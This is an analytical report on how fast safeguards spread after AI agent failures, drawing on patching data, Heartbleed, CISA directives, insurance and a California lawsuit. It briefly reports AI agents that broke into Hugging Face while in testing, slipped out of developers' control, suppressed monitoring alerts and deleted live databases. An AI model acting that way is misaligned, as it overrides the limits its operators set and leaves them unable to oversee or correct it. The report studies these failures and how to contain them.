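A more worrying objection is that companies will avoid looking for problems they would have to report. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* cites theoretical work in which sellers who must disclose bad test results may choose not to test. SB 53's reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers a problem, so it never starts for a developer that doesn't review its transcripts.

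Suppose there is a chance p that an undiscovered incident exists. Searching costs c. If the company finds the incident, it must disclose it at a cost of D. If it doesn't look, there is a chance q that an outsider exposes the incident, which costs the company a larger amount, L. Leaving aside the value of fixing the fault, the company gains from looking only if this is positive:

gain from looking = p × (q × L − D) − c

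Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company has had an incident, and investigating costs $50,000. Disclosing an incident it finds would cost $1 million, while having outsiders expose one it hadn't found would cost $3 million. If outsiders would expose the incident 20% of the time, investigating leaves the company $90,000 worse off on average than not investigating. If they would expose it 60% of the time, investigating leaves it $30,000 better off. The objection that disclosure laws discourage companies from investigating is therefore strongest for incidents that outsiders are unlikely to notice. These include many agent failures, among them at least two of the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

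Anthropic searched its transcripts anyway, but it could do so knowing that the law probably let it decide what to publish. It might have searched less widely if every discovery had triggered a report and a possible penalty. However, the formula leaves out any desire a company has to fix its faults, and Anthropic's decision suggests that this can be a strong reason to search.

Evidence from existing mandates is mildly reassuring about the worry that disclosure laws lead companies to hide incidents or stop looking for them. Companies first responded to the SEC rule by reporting too much. Kim and colleagues found that firms repaired more control weaknesses under the breach laws, which would have been hard to do without looking for them. Neither finding rules out that some companies stopped looking, because undetected incidents do not appear in studies.

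How companies fare after disclosing voluntarily may matter as much as the mandates. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face break-in. A lawsuit may push developers to adopt safeguards more than a $1 million penalty for failing to file a report would. But OpenAI had published a detailed account of its own mistakes, including the warnings its staff missed, and lawyers for other developers could reasonably advise them to publish less.

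## How quickly do fixes spread once a flaw is public?

Disclosing a failure protects other organizations only if they act on it. Nobody knows how long that takes for most safeguards, but researchers can measure it almost to the day for flaws in ordinary software. This is possible because everyone can learn of the flaw on the same date and install the same patch, and researchers can usually scan for machines that still lack it.

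Attackers ignore most flaws, so CISA keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have already used, and gives US federal agencies deadlines for fixing them. In February 2026 the catalog held 1,517 of the more than 315,000 published flaws, according to Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026). A company that leaves one of these flaws open takes a proven risk, much like a company that read about the Replit incident and still left its agents with write access to live data.

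### How to read a survival curve

A survival curve shows the share of systems that remain unrepaired as time passes. What survives is the flaw, so a curve that drops quickly is good news. In a simple version, some organizations repair at a steady rate and the rest never do:

share still exposed after t days = N + (1 − N) × 0.5^(t/h)

N is the share that never repair. The half-life, h, is the time it takes for half of the others to do so.

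Suppose 40% of organizations never fix a flaw, and the number still exposed among the other 60% halves every 10 days. After a week, about 77% of all organizations remain exposed (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.62). After 30 days, about 48% do (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.125). After three months the figure is about 40%, and it stays there.

A median repair time can be misleading if it leaves out organizations that never make the repair. The median is 10 days among organizations that eventually make it, but it takes 26 days for half of all organizations to do so. If more than half never made the repair, there would be no median for all organizations, but the median among those that did would still be 10 days.

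### The record for 2025

Organizations fully repaired only 26% of flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). The median time to full repair rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop reported that the data cover more than 13,000 organizations. The median organization had 11 KEV flaws to patch in the earlier year and about 50% more in 2025.

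Verizon's report also includes a survival curve from Qualys, which sells tools for finding and repairing flaws. Qualys analyzed about a billion records, which it calls instances, each following one flaw on one machine. The table shows the share of instances still open at various times after CISA added the flaw to its catalog. Each year runs from November to October.

| Days since CISA listed the flaw | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
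|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Qualys also measured from the day a scan first found the flaw on the machine, and in 2025, 60% of instances were still open a week after that day. Qualys gives a median repair time of nine days, far shorter than Verizon's 43. The two figures are based on different counts and on different ways of handling flaws that nobody has repaired.

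| Figure for 2025 | What it describes | When the clock starts | Unrepaired cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% fully repaired | One flaw across a whole organization | No clock | Included |
| 43-day median | One flaw across a whole organization | Detection | Probably left out |
| 68% open after a week | One flaw on one machine | CISA's listing | Included |
| 60% open after a week | One flaw on one machine | Detection | Included |
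| 9-day median | One flaw on one machine | Detection | Left out |

The nine-day median and the 60% of instances still open after seven days come from the same curve. Organizations closed 91% of instances by the end of the period, and half of those, or about 46% of all instances, took nine days or less. That is consistent with 40% being closed after seven days.

Verizon's figures look much worse because an organization has fully repaired a flaw only when it has patched every affected machine. Suppose each machine has a 91% chance of being patched, independently of the others. An organization with 14 affected machines would then have only a 27% chance of patching them all (0.91^14 ≈ 0.27). In practice the chances are not independent, since one administrator may look after all the machines, but the example shows how 91% and 26% can both be right.

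The same reasoning may explain why Verizon's median rose while Qualys' median stayed at nine days in both 2024 and 2025. With a half-life of 10 days and no holdouts, an organization with six affected machines has an even chance of patching them all within about 32 days. With 13 machines, reaching an even chance takes about 43 days, even though each machine is patched just as quickly. Similarly, a company's typical agent could get safer quickly while the company remained exposed for months through one forgotten agent.

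In the Qualys data, the average time from detection to repair fell from 32 days in 2024 to under 24 in 2025, but this probably isn't a real improvement. The average leaves out instances that are still open, and there were many more of those in 2025. It will rise as organizations repair them.

### Is there a speed limit?

Qualys blames the worse results on volume. The number of instances in its data rose by 78% in a year, to 527 million, and the number still open after 28 days rose from 80 million to 184 million. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) cites Verizon's suggestion that the data may be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for repair, a limit that no process dependent on human approval can exceed. The share of instances still open a week after detection supports this idea, since it stayed between 58% and 64% in all four years despite new tools and more pressure from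 regulators.

Qualys sells the automated repair it recommends, so its explanation deserves more caution than its counts. The number of organizations it covers also grew over the four years, and newcomers may patch more slowly than established customers. If there is a limit on how fast organizations can patch, it seems to apply mainly to the first week. The share of flaws still open after 28 days fell from 45% to 27% between 2022 and 2024, so organizations can get faster after that first week.

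The slowest repairs matter, but the median does not show how long they take. In 2025, the share of open instances fell only from 9.7% to 9.0% between day 280 and day 364, which suggests that organizations had nearly stopped working on the rest. Qualys measures exposure by multiplying the number of vulnerable machines by the days each stays vulnerable. For Follina, a Windows flaw disclosed in 2022, the average affected organization had about 400 vulnerable machines. These accumulated roughly 20,800 days of exposure after disclosure, 70% of it after day 23, when more than half of the machines already had the patch.

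Days of exposure are also a good measure for agent failures, because most of these failures don't require an attacker. An agent with too much access can wreck a database on any day it still has that access.

### Repair after a warning and after an attack

Most patching data can't show whether organizations respond to the news of a flaw or to attacks that exploit it, because the two often come close together. In 2002, the attacks came six weeks after the news, but for many recent flaws they came first.

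On July 30 that year, the developers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts web traffic, announced a flaw that let an attacker take over a web server, and released patches the same day. In *Security holes... Who cares?*, Rescorla (2003) followed 891 servers that used the software. Twice a day, he sent each server a message one byte too long, which repaired servers rejected and vulnerable ones accepted without harm.

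Administrators repaired 16% of the servers within a day and fewer than a quarter within a week. After three weeks, repairs had almost stopped, with about 60% of the servers still vulnerable. On September 13, someone reported Slapper, a worm that exploited the flaw and spread from machine to machine by itself. A second wave of repairs then began. When it leveled off, about a third of the servers were still vulnerable.

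The patch was already available when the worm appeared, so the attack itself prompted the second wave of patching. Some administrators may have missed the July announcement, but Rescorla doubts that this explains the whole second wave, because news of the worm spread through the same channels. He thinks administrators fell into three roughly equal groups: those who acted on the warning, those who waited for an attack, and those who did nothing. Waiting is sometimes reasonable, because patches can be faulty. The first OpenSSL update, for example, left servers open to attacks that could crash them.

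This evidence covers a single flaw, and Rescorla's probes could not detect whether a server had the worm. Some administrators in the second wave may have been cleaning up after an infection of their own servers rather than responding to someone else's.

If companies that use agents behave like Rescorla's administrators, many that did not act on the warning in the joint guidance CISA announced in May 2026 should have acted after the break-in at Hugging Face two months later. The caution in VentureBeat's August survey would fit that. But Slapper threatened every server with the flaw, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face posed no direct threat to a company that uses an agent to sort invoices. The second wave of fixes should therefore be smaller among companies that use agents.

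Rescorla also found that almost no administrators used the easiest fix. The flaw affected only servers that accepted an outdated version of the encryption protocol, so an administrator could close it by changing one setting and restarting the server, with hardly any side effects. No more than 10 of the 891 servers ever appeared to have made this change. The most likely reason is that people did not know about it, since over 90% of software vendors' notices didn't mention that only servers accepting the old version were at risk. Removing an AI agent's write access is about as easy, but few companies may do it after a news story about a deleted database if the story leaves out which permission made the deletion possible.

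Most administrators who had installed the faulty first update didn't bother with the second. The developers had this better version ready ten days after the announcement, but fewer than 5% of the servers were running it 27 days after the announcement. Rescorla concludes that users have a "limited appetite for security fixes" and that developers should put everything into the first one. If companies likewise give an agent failure only one round of attention, those that start by blocking a single command may never adopt the general safeguard.

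### Heartbleed: a fast patch and an unfinished repair

A worse OpenSSL flaw, Heartbleed, became public on April 7, 2014, twelve years after the first. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and the private key the server uses to prove its identity. The patch stopped further leaks, but a thief who already had the key could still impersonate the site. For a full repair, the operator also had to create a new key, get a new certificate (the file that confirms that the key belongs to the site) and revoke the old one.

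*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimates that between 24% and 55% of encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first. All but five of the top 100 sites were safe within about a day, and all of them were within two days. Across the top million, 11.5% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable after two days. That share then fell much more slowly. Most of the progress came in the first two weeks, and 3.1% were still vulnerable in early June.

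Patching went far better for Heartbleed than in 2002. Heartbleed was front-page news and took little skill to exploit, and automatic updates probably helped too. But operators were much less thorough about replacing certificates. While 73% of vulnerable servers got the patch, only 10% of the sites still vulnerable two days after disclosure replaced their certificates within a month. Of the sites with new certificates, 14% had kept the old key, so the replacement didn't protect them. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, also found that operators never reissued most of the vulnerable certificates.

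The 10% figure somewhat understates how well operators as a whole responded, because it excludes those who did everything in the first two days. Among all encrypted sites in the top million, 23% got new certificates between April 9 and April 30, although some of those replacements would have been routine.

Operators may have been slow to replace their certificates after Heartbleed because nobody had proved that their keys were stolen. In 2008, a flaw in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, had made keys easy to guess, so affected keys were clearly unsafe. Durumeric and colleagues found that operators patched the Debian flaw more slowly than Heartbleed but replaced their certificates faster. People seem to put off a laborious step when they can tell themselves it might be unnecessary.

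Forward secrecy is a way of setting up encrypted connections so that someone who steals a server's key can't use it to decrypt traffic recorded earlier. It limits the damage whatever flaw exposed the key. Durumeric and colleagues expected more sites to adopt it after Heartbleed, but the share of connections using it rose by 4.2% between March and April, no more than it had between January and February, and then stayed almost the same until August.

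Operators were less likely to take a measure the further it went beyond the immediate fault. Most installed the patch, few dealt properly with the keys that might have leaked, and there is no sign that the incident led them to adopt the broader protection. This is some of the clearest evidence for the local-repair view, because the same operators faced all three choices at the same time. It also suggests that the patching rate would be a poor guide to how many companies adopt general safeguards after an agent failure.

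### Telling operators which machines to fix

Three weeks after the disclosure, hundreds of thousands of machines were still vulnerable, and Durumeric and colleagues used them for an experiment. They excluded devices such as printers and firewalls, many of which their owners could not patch. For most of the rest, they looked up each network's address for reporting abuse and randomly split the contacts into two groups. They emailed the first group on April 28 and the second on May 7. Each email listed the vulnerable machines and linked to a guide to fixing them.

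| Share of contacts with at least one machine newly patched | Emailed on April 28 | Not yet emailed |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 day | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| After 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

The first emails went to a randomly chosen group, so the gap between the two groups shows the effect of the emails. Comparing companies before and after an agent failure can't isolate an effect in this way. After eight days, the notified group was 47% more likely to have started patching, a lead of about 13 percentage points. The second group caught up after it was emailed too, and both groups leveled off at around 57%. The emails clearly sped up repairs, but it is less certain that they raised the final share, because by then both groups had received them.

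The emails can't have worked mainly by telling people about Heartbleed. Seventeen of the people emailed answered a short survey, and all of them already knew about the flaw and had acted on it. When asked why some machines were still vulnerable, they mostly said that they did not control those machines directly or that their own scans had missed them. The sample is small, and people who reply to such surveys are probably more diligent than average, but the answers suggest that some repairs are slow because organizations don't know which machines are vulnerable.

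Companies that use agents are likely to have this difficulty too, since nearly half of those in the EMA survey had no reliable inventory of their agents. A message naming the agent and the credential that needs changing might help them much more than another news story about a deleted database.

### Which agent safeguards spread like patches?

Patches have two big advantages over most agent safeguards. Someone else has already written and tested the patch, so an administrator only has to install it, and the software normally still does everything it did before. A company that restricts an agent has to work out which access the agent needs, which is often unclear until something stops working. It may then have to redesign the job. Afterwards, the agent can do less without help, and many companies bought an agent so that it could work on its own.

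The nearest data on this kind of work come from Verizon, which looked at how long outside suppliers took to fix weaknesses in their cloud accounts. The suppliers fixed half of their problems involving multifactor authentication, an extra check at login, within a month. Fixing half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions took almost eight months. The difference makes sense, because finding out who needs a permission is harder than switching on a login check. But these suppliers were not reacting to a famous incident, and the eight-month figure mixes permissions with passwords, so it is only a rough guide to how quickly organizations fix flaws in agents.

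If restrictions on agents spread with a half-life of eight months, 92% of companies would still be exposed after a month and 35% after a year, even if every company eventually acted. That is much slower than the KEV curve, where more than half of instances are closed within four weeks.

But some agent safeguards could spread much faster than any patch. Many companies use agents through a service that the developer runs on its own computers. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, and every customer gets the change immediately, with nothing to install. Suppose 70% of agents run on services whose developers add a safeguard on day 5, while the other 30% follow the first example in this section. After a week, 23% of agents would remain exposed, compared with 77% if each company had to act for itself.

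With both OpenSSL flaws, a few central providers had a large effect on how quickly fixes spread. In 2002, only 15% of the servers in the networks of Verio, a large hosting company, were still vulnerable after 27 days, compared with 71% among operators with no more than four servers in the sample. Two days after Heartbleed was disclosed, 10 networks, nearly all belonging to hosting or cloud companies, held more than half of the vulnerable servers. When several of these companies patched their machines about two weeks later, the vulnerable share of encrypted servers across the internet fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a single day.

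But until that day, all of their customers were exposed. Another hosting company, Alabanza, did nothing about the 2002 flaw until the Slapper worm appeared, and then patched everything. Relying on a central provider replaces many separate decisions with one, and if that decision is late or wrong, every customer is affected.

Agent safeguards therefore fall into several groups, depending on who has to act and how much work it takes:

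| Who has to act | Safeguards | Cost to the deploying company | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer or hosting company, once for all customers | Training a model to stop when a task is broken, filters that block harmful actions, a delay before deletions take effect | Small, though a filter may block legitimate work | Days or weeks after the provider decides |
| The deploying company, by installing an update | A new version of a coding agent, or of a sandbox on the company's own machines | Usually small | Similar to patches |
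| The deploying company, by changing a setting | Removing write access, requiring approval for deletions | Some of the agent's autonomy | Quick if people know which setting matters |
| The deploying company, by redesigning work | Separate databases for testing and live data, credentials matched to each task, backups that agents can't delete, staff to review actions and answer alerts | Autonomy, speed and staff time | Months, if it happens |

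The row a fix belongs in can vary by company. Separating testing from live data would require a redesign at a company that built its own systems, but Replit made the change for its customers. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers gets the central changes only if it installs them, so for that company they belong in the second row.

Changes that developers make centrally also can't replace the slower ones. A developer can make an agent less likely to do something harmful, but usually can't see or limit what each customer has given it access to. At PocketOS, a better-trained model might have asked for help when its credential didn't match. It might also have used the token anyway, and then only a narrower token, a delay or a separate backup would have prevented the loss. The safeguards that spread fastest therefore mostly reduce how often agents go wrong. Many of the safeguards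 that limit the damage spread more slowly because thousands of companies have to do tedious work to put them in place.

Nobody can yet chart how quickly companies restrict their agents' permissions after a flaw becomes public. Rescorla and Durumeric could test web servers from outside because anyone can connect to them, but an outsider can't test what a company's agents are able to delete. A hosting company could measure part of this. Railway, for instance, issues the tokens that its customers give to agents, so it should be able to tell which ones give access to a whole account. It could email a random half of the customers with such tokens, naming the token and explaining how to restrict it, and compare the two groups a week later. If Heartbleed is any guide, the emails would noticeably speed up fixes, but a large minority of customers would still do nothing.

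## What makes a safeguard spread to organizations that were never hit?

A company that ignores the news about an agent failure may still adopt a safeguard because someone else turns it on or insists on it. Vendors can change the default settings of their products, and governments can issue binding rules. Insurers and large customers can refuse to deal with companies that lack the safeguard. Courts can make one company pay for the harm it caused, which gives others a reason to adopt the safeguard to avoid similar liability.

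### Vendors change the default

A vendor's default reaches most customers because few of them ever change it. Snowflake, whose customers store and analyze data on its servers, changed a default after thieves used stolen passwords in spring 2024 to log in to customers' accounts and steal data. The accounts did not require multifactor authentication (MFA), an extra check at login. Snowflake offered MFA, but customers had to turn it on. Mandiant, a security firm that investigated the thefts, reported that about 165 organizations were potentially exposed.

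Two months after the breach, Snowflake let administrators require MFA for all their users, according to ITPro's *New Snowflake security policies mean admins can now enforce mandatory MFA*. Snowflake took much longer to make MFA compulsory. The 2026 dates below come from the schedule in its *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Administrators can require MFA |
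| October 2024 | New accounts have MFA on by default |
| September 2025 to January 2026 | Everyone who uses a password in Snowflake's web interface needs MFA |
| May to July 2026 | New users need it everywhere, including in connected reporting tools |
| August to October 2026 | All users need it everywhere, and applications can no longer log in with a password |

Snowflake planned to block password-only logins by November 2025. It moved the final date to August 2026, and then to October 2026 after customers complained that the milestones were too complex. The October date is 29 months after the thefts, even though the safeguard already existed. The longest exemptions went to outside reporting tools and to applications that log in automatically, because customers had built working systems around passwords.

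Snowflake presented its later MFA requirement as part of its commitment to CISA's Secure by Design pledge, a voluntary promise by software makers that includes wider use of MFA. CISA launched the pledge in early May 2024, a few weeks before the thefts became public. The thefts probably explain why Snowflake acted so quickly in July, but both the thefts and the pledge seem to have contributed to the later requirement.

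Amazon took even longer, and no single incident explains its decision. In 2017, researchers repeatedly found private data in storage "buckets" that Amazon's customers had accidentally opened to the public. Amazon introduced a setting in 2018 that overrides such mistakes, but did not turn it on for all new buckets until April 2023. Older buckets kept their existing settings.

How much a default for new accounts achieves depends on how fast the product is growing. If the number of accounts grows by a fraction g each year and nobody closes one, then after t years:

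share of accounts older than the change = 1 / (1 + g)^t

If vendors apply a safer default only to new customers' accounts and the number of accounts grows 20% a year, 58% of accounts would still predate the change after three years. If the number quadruples every year, only 6% would predate it after two. Agents are spreading quickly, so the default could reach most of them soon. It would reach fewer if companies run new agents in old accounts with old credentials, as many probably do.

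The best examples for agents are still Replit's separate databases and Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions. Snowflake's change does little to limit agents. Its final stage requires applications to log in with something safer than a password, which helps keep thieves out, but an agent with a valid key can still delete whatever the key allows.

### Binding rules and the federal patching deadlines

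A binding rule reaches organizations that would not have acted on advice. One of the best-measured examples in computer security is CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a November 2021 directive that ordered US federal civilian agencies to fix the flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog by set deadlines. CISA justified the directive, which was not a response to one famous attack, with data showing that attackers had used fewer than 4% of known flaws but often began using those within days.

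Two sets of figures compare the agencies with organizations that the directive did not cover:

| | Federal agencies | Other organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws with a one-week deadline, share fixed on time | 54% | 34% |
| Fall in the share of KEV flaws left open for 45 days or more | 72% | 31% |

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used internet scans by the security company Bitsight and found that, across all deadlines, federal agencies fixed 63% more KEV flaws on time than other organizations, a gap of about 15 percentage points. But this compares the groups only after the directive, and federal agencies may have been faster before it too.

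The second row helps with that problem because it measures change. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by CISA staff members Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, compares federal agencies with state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure that used CISA's scanning service. The share of long-open flaws fell to 28% of its starting level at the agencies and to 69% at the others. If the agencies would otherwise have improved as much as the others did, the directive cut the share that would have remained by 59% (1 − 0.28/0.69 ≈ 0.59).

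That is a large effect, though CISA was judging its own program and did not give the starting levels. Agencies may have improved more because their systems were more neglected to begin with. The comparison group was probably more diligent than most, since its members had signed up for scans that told them about flaws in their systems, but that would make the directive look less effective than it was. Both sources support the same conclusion, and I see no obvious single bias that would explain both results.

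The other group's 31% improvement may partly reflect the catalog itself, which anyone can use and several security companies have built into their products. A public list can help organizations that have no legal duty to follow it. But the agencies with deadlines improved much more, even though the directive did not penalize missed deadlines, as SecurityWeek notes. Those agencies did have to report their progress to CISA.

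### Which rules apply to agents?

Nothing similar seems to exist for agents. The joint guidance of May 2026 covers developers, vendors and the companies that operate agents, but it only advises them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, and using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. They also recommend extending access in phases and being ready to withdraw it after a failure. When an agent is uncertain, they advise that it stop by default and refer the matter to a person. Companies that already let agents change live systems without human review, as many in VentureBeat's surveys did, can ignore this advice without breaking any law specific to agents.

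The binding rules mostly cover developers. They include the incident-reporting laws in California and New York, and Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require such audits. Auditors could carry lessons from one developer to the next, as financial auditors seem to do between clients after a data breach. But if they concentrate on finished models and written policies, they could miss the test environments where most of the 2026 break-ins began.

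Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of December 4. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
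- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of these would give a furniture retailer a direct instruction to remove its agents' write access to live data. Approval before release also might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the models were still in testing.

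### Insurers after the ransomware wave

An insurer sees claims from many companies, so it can notice when the companies filing them repeatedly lack the same safeguard. It can then charge more to customers without that safeguard, or refuse to cover them, even if they have never had an incident.

After heavy losses from ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's data and demand payment, many cyber insurers raised their prices steeply around 2021 and started to require multi-factor authentication (MFA). Companies seem to have responded. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2022*, 97% of organizations with cyber insurance said they had changed their defenses to improve their insurance position, and 64% had introduced new technology. But Sophos sells security products, and the survey doesn't show how many of these organizations adopted MFA or would have done so anyway.

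It is harder to show that the demands reduced losses. Insurers track the loss ratio:

loss ratio = cost of claims ÷ premiums

According to the rating agency Fitch, the ratio of claims to premiums for separate cyber policies in the United States fell from about two-thirds in 2021 to under half in 2022. A price rise can produce such a drop, so the drop alone doesn't show that MFA worked. If prices rise by 50% and claims stay the same, a ratio of 66% falls to 44% without any company becoming safer. Ransomware gangs also collected less money in 2022, possibly in part because the war in Ukraine disrupted them.

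The insurance broker Marsh McLennan provides better evidence in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), which compared clients' answers about their safeguards with their later claims. Organizations that used MFA for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data were 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack. Partial use helped much less. Companies that use MFA widely may also take other precautions, so some of the difference may not be due to MFA.

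A company can also tell its insurer that it meets a requirement when it doesn't. In 2022, the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used MFA, but Travelers found that it used MFA only to protect its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation. Such cases give other companies a reason to answer honestly, but insurers often check the answers only after a loss.

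### Insurers and AI losses

Insurers have not yet settled how to treat agent failures. Cyber policies usually assume an attacker, and Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports uncertainty over whether an autonomous AI system counts as one and who is liable for what it does. In *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, Salangsang (2026) raises the question using the PocketOS deletion, which involved no attacker.

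AXA XL, a large insurer, has published four examples of AI losses that different policies might cover: payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that AXA XL did not say which policy would pay for each. An agent that deletes its own company's database does not clearly match any of the four examples.

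Some insurers are excluding AI losses altogether. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, says that insurers are adding exclusions faster than cover. An exclusion could encourage a company to adopt safeguards only if the company knows it must now pay for its own losses, and Kenneally says that most companies don't know they have lost their cover. Unlike the demand for MFA, an exclusion also doesn't specify which safeguard to adopt.

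The main objection to relying on insurers is that they lack the data to know which safeguards work. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that require human approval for deletions and 1,000 that don't. The first group makes 5 claims in a year and the second makes 10. Human approval appears to halve the losses, but chance could easily produce that gap:

z ≈ (10 − 5) / √(10 + 5) ≈ 1.3

With 20 and 40 claims, z would be about 2.6, which is fairly convincing. Few insurers are likely to have that many comparable agent claims, and both agents and their safeguards may have changed by the time an insurer does.

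But insurers don't need precise estimates for every safeguard. They can see from a few cases that a backup is useless if the agent can delete it, just as they could see that a second login check makes a stolen password less useful. They can also require activity logs, which would produce better data from later claims. I find this argument convincing for old, well-understood safeguards such as separate backups, but much less convincing for new ones, such as a second AI model that reviews an agent's plans, because nobody knows how often those fail.

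### Customers' contracts

A large customer can write a safeguard into its contracts and so reach suppliers that no regulator covers. Federal patching rules are starting to spread this way. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), CISA replaced its 2021 directive in June 2026, and the new version does not bind contractors but requires agencies to review their contracts with those that support or operate their systems. Anthropic also used this approach when it set conditions for the outside evaluators of its models.

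This could matter most for small companies, which seldom have an auditor or a supervisor asking about their agents. Any of PocketOS's customers could have asked whether an agent could delete the company's backups. But few small customers know to ask, or have the bargaining power to insist on an answer. Banks and governments have the knowledge and the bargaining power, so their suppliers will probably face these conditions first.

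### Liability and the California suit

Lawsuits work more slowly. In 2017, Target paid $18.5 million to settle with 47 states and the District of Columbia over the theft of its customers' card details in late 2013. The settlement required Target to separate its card data from the rest of its network and to have an outsider assess its security. Only Target had to comply, but other retailers could now read what the states considered adequate. It is unclear how many followed the settlement's terms, and some had probably adopted similar safeguards in the three and a half years between the theft and the settlement.

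The first big test for agents is California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. On August 4, a group of states wrote to OpenAI about the incident, and in September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights shared by a whole community. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

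The size of the penalty depends largely on what counts as a violation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the court counted each of the 54 or more undisclosed incidents as one violation, the penalty would be at least $270,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted a million misleading statements to users, the penalty would be $5 billion.

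Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own reports, including one that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers may become wary of publishing as much. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of revealing too few incidents. If that claim succeeds, disclosing too little will also become risky, at least for companies that advertise their safety.

In principle, the suit could also affect companies that use agents. California's Unfair Competition Law covers businesses of all kinds, unlike the state's law on advanced AI models. A retailer that promised to protect customers' data and then gave an agent unrestricted access to it might face a similar claim. Liability gives a company much less reason to adopt safeguards if its agent would destroy only the company's own records, because there may be no outsider to sue it.

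Fear of liability can also change practice without a lawsuit. Mills (2026), in *Enterprise AI Agents Expand Despite Security Risks*, reports that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab cited this fear as one reason for blocking outside agents from customers' accounts.

### Which measures did the incidents prompt?

The timing supports a causal link between the July break-in and the California suit, but not between the break-in and most of the AI rules that came after it.

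| Measure | Does it bind anyone? | Who it covers | Role of the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, May 2026 | No | Developers, vendors and companies that use agents | None from the July break-in, which came later |
| Illinois audits | Yes, from 2028 | Large developers | Probably small |
| Bills in Congress | Not unless they pass | Mainly developers | Added support for ideas already under discussion |
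| California suit | Only through a court order or settlement | OpenAI | Clearly prompted it |
| Insurers' exclusions and conditions | Yes, through the policy | Companies that buy the policy | Unclear |

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, but the legislature's regular session normally ends in May, so lawmakers had probably passed the bill before the break-in. In Washington, people who already wanted regulation used the incidents as new arguments. Senator Mark Warner said Anthropic's July disclosure showed that "legislatively we're correct" to require testing of advanced models, Insurance Journal reported. President Trump said the government was "looking at controls".

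Incidents can still turn a stalled bill into a law, but that doesn't show that lawmakers studied the failure and designed a safeguard to match. The companies that use agents have the most to gain from such a safeguard, yet they appear in the table mostly as readers of advice and buyers of insurance.

### Can a rushed rule lock in the wrong safeguard?

Requiring regular password changes is a well-known example of a bad security rule that lasted. NIST published guidance in 2003 that helped make the requirement standard practice. People responded by choosing weak passwords and changing one character each time. NIST reversed the advice in 2017, but many organizations had already written it into their policies.

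A rule about agents could easily go wrong in a similar way. If lawmakers had acted in August 2026, they might have required sealed environments for cybersecurity tests, because the known break-ins had started in those tests. The rule would have missed the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October, in which agents misused their permission to browse the web. Requiring human approval of every action could also fail, because people who approve hundreds of actions a day soon stop reading them.

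Slow approval rules can also lead teams to use agents without declaring them, and nobody will restrict an agent they don't know about. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes interviews that Amazon's cloud business conducted with 154 executives. At some organizations, a two-week experiment might wait a month for approval, so teams stopped asking for it. Amazon has a reason to dislike approval rules because it sells the services these teams want to use, but the behavior is easy to believe.

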